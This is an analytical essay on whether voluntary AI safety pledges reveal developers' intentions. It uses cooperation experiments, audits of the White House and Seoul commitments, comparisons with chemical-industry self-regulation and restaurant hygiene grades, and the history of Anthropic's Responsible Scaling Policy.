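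In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. The prospect of grades mainly changed what people said. When grading came after the pledges or at the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 they proposed without grading. Contributions rose most when grading came at the end, by 19%, which lowered the average chance of disaster from 84% to 62%. The rise in contributions was not statistically significant (P = .112), and there was no clear rise in the other two versions with grading.

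All four versions included pledges, so the experiment measures what peer review adds to pledges and cannot show how much people would have given without them. The results also show how far players believed one another. For each extra chip that the others pledged on average, a player expected them to give about half a chip more. For each extra chip that a player expected from the others, the player gave about three-quarters of a chip more. Multiplying the two, a player gave about 0.4 chips more for each extra chip the others pledged on average. This is a correlation, and groups that were more cooperative from the start may account for some of it.

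Low pledges were more informative than high ones. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but only some of those who pledged a lot gave generously, an example of partial pooling. The students seem to have understood this. Before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades to players with higher pledges. Between the contribution stages, a player's grade depended only on what it had already given. At the end, if two players had given the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade.

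Barrett and Dannenberg also found that one or two players who gave very little at first almost guaranteed a bad result, because others then cut their own contributions. The six groups that failed to reach the threshold had pledged 74.5 chips on average, more than enough to pass it.

### Talk compared with penalties

Peer review had a small effect, but a large body of evidence shows that communication increases cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates from earlier experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, an average participant who could communicate would cooperate more than about 84% of those who could not.

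Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). An effect of 0.46 would put the average participant who exchanged messages ahead of about 68% of those who could not communicate. People in a discussion can question one another, make plans and notice hesitation. A developer's published policy is closer to a written message, so the lower figure is the better guide, and even that may be too high for a document reviewed by lawyers.

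Another meta-analysis, *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, drew on 187 estimates and found effects of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The two meta-analyses cover different experiments, so small differences between their averages mean little. The larger review *Institutions and cooperation* examined six decades of research on nine features of such games and found that sanctions and communication improved cooperation most. This evidence does not separate the effect of promises from that of other communication.

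Experiments on pledges alone give mixed results. Goeschl and Soldà (2023), in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, cite one in which the option to make a non-binding pledge of 75% of one's money worked as well as a binding one, and others in which pledges did not improve cooperation. They test whether the effect of a pledge depends on who makes it.

### What a promise reveals about its maker

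Goeschl and Soldà first had participants play a game in which some could promise to act generously and then keep or break that promise. They then formed groups of three, each with one member who had been able to make a promise in the first game. Only some groups learned whether that member had kept an earlier promise. Each group played five rounds, starting each round with 60 tokens in a common pot, from which each member could take up to 20. Each token was worth 10 cents to a member who took it, or 5 cents to every member if it was left in the pot. Members announced how much they intended to take before taking anything.

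In the experiment, which had 795 participants, people took less from the pot when they knew that the third member had kept a promise. The effect appeared in the first round. People also responded more cooperatively to the same pledge when it came from someone they knew to be trustworthy. When they did not know the third member's record, a trustworthy third member made no statistically significant difference. People apparently could not identify a reliable partner from pledges alone.

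Learning that the third member had broken a promise did not reduce cooperation. If rival developers behaved similarly, a good record would make a company's pledges more persuasive, but a bad one might hurt it less than signalling theory requires. The comparison is imperfect because the participants didn't know that others would see whether they had kept their earlier promise. A developer knows that rivals are watching and could keep several easy promises to build trust before breaking an important one.

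Promises can carry information even when they are free to make. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports an experiment with a trust game, in which one person must rely on another to behave fairly. People who promised to be trustworthy were more likely to act that way, even when the experimenters did not deliver their promises. But average cooperation did not fall when the experimenters removed the chance to promise. Cooperative people had been more likely to promise in the first place. In that setting, a voluntary promise revealed something about its maker without changing what the maker did, which supports the first half of the claim under test.

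Research on contracts is relevant to the claim that compulsion hides intentions. According to *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, non-binding agreements let the parties infer that each other's motives are good, whereas strict, detailed contracts leave them no chance to cooperate more than they have to. Robbins (2016) describes research finding that outside constraints raise trust at first but undermine it in the long run. Robbins argues that the effect depends on how people explain good behaviour. If they attribute it to the constraint, the constraint strongly increases trust. A rival developer would then trust the conduct the law enforces, not the other company's intentions.

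### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test needs players with hidden types and a safety measure that is optional in one version and compulsory in the other. It could use the AI race, changed so that a disaster would wipe out both players' earnings and each would have a stake in the other's care. The experimenters would privately tell 40% of the players that a disaster would cost them a further £5. Those players would have a stronger reason to be careful, but their rivals would not know who they were.

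Before the race, players could spend points on making their technology safer, and a test would then measure how safe it was. Taking the test would slow a player by half a step. In one arm, players could choose whether to promise to take it, and would pay a fine if they broke the promise. In the compulsory arms, everyone would have to take it. Because the test would be the same in every arm, a difference in what rivals concluded would come from whether players had a choice or whether results were published, and the experimenters could vary these two things separately.

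| Arm | What a rival learns before the race | Rival's belief that the player is careful, if the claim is right | The same belief according to signalling theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Optional pledge | Whether the player promised to take the test | Higher after a promise | Higher if the fine deters enough hasty players |
| Compulsory test, result secret | That the player took the test | 40% | 40% |
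| Compulsory test, result published | Whether the player passed | 40% | Higher after a pass if careful players pass more often |

The experimenters would pay each player for correctly guessing whether its rival was careful, much as Barrett and Dannenberg paid students for accurate guesses about contributions. These guesses would measure what a commitment reveals about the player who makes it. That player's later moves would show how well the commitment ensures safe conduct, and the rival's moves would show whether the rival plays differently in response. In some pairs, the computer would withhold the promise from the rival. If rivals played more safely only when they received the promise, the message itself must have affected them.

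The experiment should also vary the size of the fine. Without a fine, a pledge could be informative only if players were reluctant to lie. A large fine might lead hasty players to promise and keep their word too. Another arm could test conditional pledges by adapting a procedure from Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in which two players make pledges and either can then veto the plan.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing race study, which had between 49 and 70 pairs in each version. The share of unsafe moves in that study had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across players. With similar variation, and counting one rival per pair, the experiment would need about 90 pairs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in rivals' unsafe play, and about 360 for a 5-point change. Repeating the experiment with people who make release decisions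 at technology companies would also be useful, since they may be more sceptical than students of a competitor's promise.

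## Measured compliance in AI and in older industries

AI companies have had years to keep their safety promises, but they control most of the evidence about whether they did. This makes their compliance harder to measure than that of students in an experiment, who keep or break a promise within the hour while the experimenter records every choice. Researchers have still checked, in some detail, the pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Chemical makers and restaurants have longer records, and researchers could often measure their conduct directly.

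### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect. No one was assigned to check compliance, and a company that broke the commitments faced no penalty.

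*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited all 16 companies. The commitments did not state what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They looked for evidence only in material each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

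The two scorers agreed on 363 pairings, or 76%. Companies earned about half the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The commitments evidently left much to the reader's judgement.

One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. A company earned the point if its own documents identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Google and Inflection passed because they had made the team's assessments part of their pre-launch process and let the team use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies failed. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic had named faster safety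 work as a company-wide goal, but this did not show that it had empowered a particular team.

On this indicator Inflection beats Anthropic, although Anthropic earned 24 of the 30 points overall and Inflection only 11. A single indicator can therefore depend heavily on how a company describes its organisation. The averages across all 16 companies are more informative:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
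|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% | 6 |
| Support work on major social problems and AI education | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 |

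Companies earned an average of 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or 4 points out of 30.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Companies earned points for publishing evidence of secure storage, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. Wang and colleagues also give a higher average of 23% for this commitment. The difference comes from Palantir, which they did not consider a developer of frontier models. Palantir receives all three points by default in the higher average, but is among the 11 companies with none in the lower one.

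Automatic points affect scores at the top of the table more. Half the companies received full credit for marking generated sound and images even though they had no models that produced either. Without those points and Palantir's three, companies earned about 50% of the points that applied to them.

### What a signature told an observer

A rival could not tell from a company's signature whether the company would later document 25 of the 30 practices or 4. Signing also required little sacrifice. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with no plans to build one gave up almost nothing. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

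An early signature added no evidence of better performance once an observer knew which companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September, but the July group included all six Forum members. Forum members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, which was below the September average.

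Membership in the Forum raised companies' scores directly, because two indicators gave credit for sharing information through such a body. Without those indicators, the gap between members and the other companies narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 30. The members also included some of the world's largest technology companies, which have plenty of staff to write safety documents, so a rival might learn as much from a company's size as from its membership.

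Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, signing reflected how these companies already operated and did not change what they did. Similarly, cooperative people in the trust-game experiment were more likely to promise but would probably have cooperated anyway.

The audit cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it scored only companies that had signed and did not score their practices before they signed. xAI and Mistral, for instance, were not included. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Such a report would help, although it would still rely on a company's own account of what it would have done without the commitment.

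Another problem is that the audit measures disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. The second explanation is quite plausible for the security of model weights. The weights are a developer's most valuable property, so it has a selfish reason to guard them and to keep the details secret. The 17% average therefore reflects how little outsiders could confirm, and companies' actual security may have been considerably better.

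High scores can also mislead. Every company earned the point for describing its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation there. The researchers chose to credit a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it.

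OpenAI and Anthropic provided more persuasive evidence. They were the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. A careless developer would have more to fear from such access than from signing a general statement, so a rival could reasonably give the access more weight.

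Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a program that paid outsiders to report security flaws, but had not said that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic published a page listing the actions it had taken on each of its promises. This was more useful because it gave critics specific claims to check, though it did not prove compliance.

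### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

One promise that 16 companies made in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, was much easier to check. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to define which risks the company considered intolerable and explain how it would avoid them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

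Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was still gaining names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what the signatories had published, shows the position in the period after the deadline:

| Status in early 2025 | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
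|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax, Nvidia |

Ten of the original 16 had therefore published a framework of some kind. IBM had summarised how it already managed AI but included no policy for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

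Several companies waited until the last moment to publish their frameworks, and five of those that Wildeford listed during the Paris summit had only just appeared. The clustering suggests that the Seoul commitments affected at least the timing of publication. This is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything in the White House audit. However, the companies may already have been working on their frameworks, and each could see the others preparing to publish.

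Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded nine days after the summit opened that most signatories had not fully kept it. The group named Meta and xAI alongside Mistral, although Meta and xAI had published frameworks. A rival that counted documents would have judged compliance more favourably than one that compared them with the full terms.

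Nvidia published its framework later, according to an updated version of METR's list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a policy when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Both remained on the list of signatories, and the Seoul terms gave the other companies no way to remove them.

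### Google DeepMind's model releases

A dispute over Google DeepMind shows how hard it can be to establish that a developer has broken a pledge. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, calling it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring.

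Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups saw this way of releasing models as a failure to keep the commitments. The disagreement was largely about whether an experimental version counts as a release. Millions of people could use such a version before Google had explained its risks, and if it does not count as a release, a developer can postpone its safety report by changing the label on the product.

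A voluntary commitment constrains a developer only if others can agree that the developer has broken it. A company that misses a clear deadline can expect specific criticism, but if a word in the commitment is ambiguous, the company can dispute its meaning for months. A competitor could learn something from how Google used the ambiguity, though it could not tell whether Google had set out to avoid its promise or had just followed its usual product schedule.

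### What the 2026 scores add

Unlike the White House audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and companies that did not. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators, and its scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table lists each company's score and its voluntary commitments. The G7 report is a long questionnaire on safety practices, launched in February 2025. Companies answer it voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

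| Company | Overall score | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? | G7 report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No | No, based outside the G7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No, based outside the G7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
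| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No, based outside the G7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories average 0.67. But the signatories' scores range from the best of the nine to the worst, while both non-signatories are near the bottom. This resembles partial pooling, in which not signing is more informative than signing. The comparison is fragile because it includes only two non-signatories. Both are Chinese, and one of them, DeepSeek, has made similar promises under a separate Chinese scheme.

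The G7 report separates companies more clearly. Six of the nine are based in G7 countries, and all six signed in Seoul. The three that also completed the questionnaire have the three highest scores. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not complete it, although Meta easily had enough staff to do so. An observer seems to learn more from a detailed public report than from a signature, perhaps because a company with weak practices would have to describe them or lie.

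The index gives credit for taking part in such schemes, which accounts for some of the pattern. It also uses companies' answers to the institute's own survey. The five companies that responded received the five highest scores, but their answers may have earned them credit that the other four could also have received by responding. For example, the index describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and it bases Anthropic's status on the company's own survey response.

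The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and one indicator in its index records whether company leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. A developer can care about safety and still oppose a prohibition. The index is therefore better evidence of large differences between developers, such as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, than of small ones.

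The most demanding promise made in Seoul was to stop when risks become intolerable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' judgement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. These companies had the best records of publishing frameworks, yet they had loosened the commitments most likely to slow them down.

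### How poor performers can borrow a good name

Adverse selection occurs when an offer attracts the people or companies that make it least worthwhile. Health insurance sold at a single price appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A voluntary safety programme has the same weakness if outsiders think well of every member, because the companies with the worst records have the most to gain by joining.

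Suppose outsiders give every member of a programme a safety rating of 60, and the burden of joining is equivalent to losing 5 points. A company that would otherwise be rated 50 has a net gain of 5 points from joining, while one that would be rated 20 has a net gain of 35. Now suppose the programme expels members that fall short of its standard, and the burden of meeting that standard is equivalent to losing another 3 points for the first company and 45 for the second. The first still gains 2 points by joining, but the second would lose 10, so it stays out. Without the threat of expulsion, outsiders would eventually notice the poor performers and lower every member's rating, and the better company might then leave.

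The best-known test of this problem comes from the chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Canadian producers soon started a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety. During the years researchers studied, no outside body certified that members followed the codes, and the association had no explicit sanctions for those that did not.

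King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 American chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

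Slower progress among members does not prove that joining caused it, because the companies that joined differed from those that did not. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the effect of the programme from these differences, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. This may be because membership protected companies from criticism that would otherwise have pushed them to improve.

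By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two-thirds. A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, but its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Members may therefore have welcomed shared advice on preventing explosions while doing little about emissions.

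Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programmes, in chemical manufacturing, chemical distribution, textiles, and forestry and paper, to see whether heavier polluters were more likely to join. Their results indicate that programmes without explicit sanctions, such as Responsible Care, are open to adverse selection, and that a real threat of expulsion can prevent it. Four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between the industries as the explanation, but the finding is consistent with the reasoning about costs.

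### How far the chemical record applies to AI

AI pledges share Responsible Care's main weakness, which is that members face no penalty for non-compliance, but they have not clearly suffered from the same adverse selection. Responsible Care's members were dirtier than comparable chemical companies outside the programme, whereas the AI developers with the highest safety scores have signed almost every pledge, and the few companies that did not sign in Seoul score poorly. Mistral and Z.ai look more like free riders, since they share the credit for a pledge without having met its central requirement.

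One reason for the difference may be that governments approached the leading AI developers, so a refusal would have been conspicuous. A chemical firm could stay out of a trade association without anyone outside the industry noticing. The leading AI developers are also few enough that a rival can follow each one's record, which makes it harder for a poor performer to go unnoticed.

Expulsion would be harder to use in AI than in the chemical industry. An association of more than a hundred chemical companies can expel a small polluter and remain largely intact. If five AI developers made a pledge and expelled one member, the company that the others had most reason to worry about would no longer be bound by it. The companies could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to punish violations with a fine or the loss of a valuable shared service.

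The difference in results between pollution and accidents suggests which AI pledges are likely to work without penalties. Developers have a strong interest in preventing theft of model weights and failures that drive customers away. They have less reason to spend money preventing harms that fall mainly on outsiders, or to give up a lead to reduce a danger that every developer contributes to. A rival should therefore be cautious about treating a company's success with the first kind of pledge as evidence that it will keep the second kind.

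King and Lenox could expose the weakness of a voluntary programme only because a law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. AI has no comparable public record of how much care each developer takes. The White House audit had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so it could not distinguish companies that were careful from those that only appeared careful in their own accounts.

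### Restaurant grades on compulsory and voluntary display

Restaurants in Los Angeles provide a closer test of how mandatory disclosure affects information. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade based on its latest hygiene inspection. An A required a score of at least 90 out of 100. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let the owner decide.

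*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used the different rules and starting dates to estimate the effect of the cards. Inspection scores rose by roughly 5% where display was compulsory and by somewhat less where it was voluntary. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Customers could learn from the card even when owners had to display it, because restaurants had different grades.

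The study's most famous finding was that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that this finding did not hold up with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness later also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their rules. Inspectors may also have become more lenient, since many restaurants came to score at or just above the 90 points needed for an A. Higher grades are therefore stronger evidence that restaurants responded to the cards than that their food became safer.

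The small gap between compulsory and voluntary display fits the unravelling argument, in which customers assume the worst of any business that doesn't disclose its quality. But this does not always happen. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grades and let restaurants choose whether the county would post them online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants that earned an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that had only just qualified. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were confident enough in their reputations that they didn't need to post a grade.

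AI developers with strong reputations might behave the same way, so a rival should be cautious about assuming that a missing safety result was bad. That inference would be safer for an obscure company, because nobody could attribute its silence to confidence.

The larger obstacle to applying either case to AI is that restaurants could choose, at most, whether to display their grade. Public inspectors visited every restaurant and graded it with the same scoring system, so customers knew that a restaurant with no card in the window had still received a grade. An AI developer that promises to publish its test results usually also decides which tests to run and how to interpret them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let government bodies in the United States and Britain test their models, as Hersey notes, but no rule required them to, so a rival cannot assume that a developer publishing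 nothing has a result to withhold.

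## Company safety policies from 2022 to early 2026

The leading developers also made safety promises in their own policies, which each company could revise on its own authority. A rival can learn more from such a policy than from a pledge that governments drafted and many companies signed, because the policy reflects one developer's own choices. Those choices changed considerably between 2022 and early 2026, and the companies justified several of the changes by citing one another.

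### Claude's delay and GPT-4's system card

CSET's October 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions* compared two acts that went beyond public statements. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022, and OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not release Claude until March 2023, NDTV reports. The revenue it gave up in the meantime is the installment cost CSET described. Orland (2023) quotes the conclusion that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. Amodei gave a similar account in a February 2026 podcast interview, saying that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race and had given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude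 before ChatGPT*.

A hasty developer would be reluctant to give up a lead, so the delay is fairly good evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022. It was harder to use as a signal, because a company holding back a finished chatbot looks the same from outside as one that has not finished it. A rival must either take the company's word that it is holding a model back or find out about the model, and finding out might convince the rival that it was falling behind.

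The GPT-4 system card signaled that OpenAI would test a model carefully and be open about the results. It took staff time to produce and gave critics a list of the model's faults in the company's own words. CSET found that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks received the card well, but that it did less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview four months before it published the GPT-4 system card. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an older model that OpenAI's customers were already using, which is presumably why the company did not publish comparable safety tests for it. Its popularity alarmed other technology companies, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. Rivals thus changed course in response to a product that OpenAI had not intended as a message about safety.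 There is no sign that the system card slowed any of them down.

OpenAI's leaders considered how releases affect rivals. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduces from a court case, Altman proposed releasing a model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as the older GPT-3. He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new competitors to raise money. ChatGPT, a different kind of product released two months later, encouraged competitors instead.

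### The dispute with Sam Altman

Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was also a member of OpenAI's board. Altman reprimanded her by email, saying that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism. He was complaining about how a regulator might read the paper's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic.

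The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, drawing on The New Yorker, reports that Altman then tried to have Toner removed. Other directors compared accounts and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but pressure from staff and Microsoft led to his return after four and a half days, and Toner lost her seat. Altman reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and described the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

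The dispute suggests that people inside a developer may face serious consequences for saying that a competitor behaved better, so outsiders are unlikely to hear such judgements often. It does not settle whether the paper's interpretation of the two signals was correct.

### Whether the delay slowed the race

In an interview that Tech Newsday reports, Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". That would be roughly the time between when Anthropic could have released Claude and the launch of ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT, although Anthropic was a much less familiar company.

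Sceptics reply that Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude only changed which company started the race. Some have speculated, without direct evidence, that OpenAI's staff knew about Claude before ChatGPT came out and that this encouraged OpenAI to release its own chatbot. If they are right, the delay postponed public excitement by a few months but did not relieve the pressure on Anthropic's closest rival, which is the pressure that matters most in a race.

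A reader responding to Orland's article raised a different objection: nobody would ever release anything if every developer waited for another to go first. Someone worried about the pace of AI might welcome that outcome, but it would last only until one company released something. Anthropic's restraint ended this way. Amodei says the company felt free to release its own product once a competitor had released a similar one. Its best-known act of caution therefore depended on what rivals did, years before its written policy gave such a condition so much prominence.

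### The Responsible Scaling Policy as an if-then promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft of a model if that model could, for example, help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones.

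The promise had force because Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready, a commitment GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The revision history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) restates the pledge as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

A company can make an if-then promise without having to do much right away. In 2023 no model was close to the higher thresholds, so a hasty developer could have published the same policy and put off dealing with the consequences. Rivals learn more when a model approaches a threshold and the developer has to decide whether to slow down, spend money or find a reason why the threshold does not apply.

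In May 2025, Anthropic could not establish whether its new model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Because it could have used that uncertainty to justify doing nothing, this is better evidence of its intentions than the original announcement. How much better depends on how much Anthropic gave up, and in the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the burden on its operations as reasonable.

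The post also says Anthropic wanted the policy to be a "forcing function" that would make its own teams treat safeguards as launch requirements. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing those teams to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers. It expected that evidence gathered at each threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar policies because Anthropic had one.

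### Imitation and shared pressure

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged both companies and that they acted "within a few months", which describes OpenAI's timing better than Google DeepMind's.

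The order of events is consistent with other developers imitating Anthropic, but governments were also pushing developers to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework days before the Seoul summit, where it and other companies promised to publish one. The company could have released the same framework at the same time even if Anthropic had never written a policy.

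One way to separate the two explanations is to look for copied details that no government had requested. In footnotes to its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. Government pressure may explain why OpenAI had a framework at all, but it does not explain why the company borrowed these details.

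Companies can copy procedures with little effort, however. Stronger evidence of influence would be a rival adopting a safeguard that slowed it down or lost it customers. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced filters similar to its own, which are meant to block help with biological weapons. It does not name them, and a company might have built such filters without Anthropic's example after finding that its own models gave dangerous answers.

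Pressure from staff and customers is harder to distinguish from imitation, because the first company to act can create that pressure. A business customer that has read one supplier's safety framework may ask another supplier for one. Recruits can exert similar pressure, as Amodei describes.

"Race to the top" is therefore a reasonable description of how the safety frameworks spread, but there is much less evidence that it describes how quickly companies developed their models. The frameworks also shaped later laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to have them, so even companies that Anthropic's example didn't influence may now have to write a similar policy.

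### Missing definitions and missing reports

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, because nobody could yet say what protections such advanced models would need. Under the 2023 policy, the company was supposed to define ASL-4 before it began training ASL-3 models. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, ASL-4 still had no full definition. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in the meantime, so the company and its critics could disagree about which version it had to follow.

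The lack of a definition for ASL-4 made Anthropic's policy a weaker signal. Rivals can judge what a developer will give up under an if-then promise only if both the condition and the required response are specific. Here they could not estimate how long Anthropic might have to pause or what it would have to build before continuing. A hasty developer could have made that part of the promise as easily as a careful one.

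Anthropic had also issued version 2.2 of its policy eight days before it released Opus 4. The revision narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. There may have been good technical reasons for this, since a company can hardly defend itself against its most trusted engineers at short notice. But the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed the policy to fit the release date.

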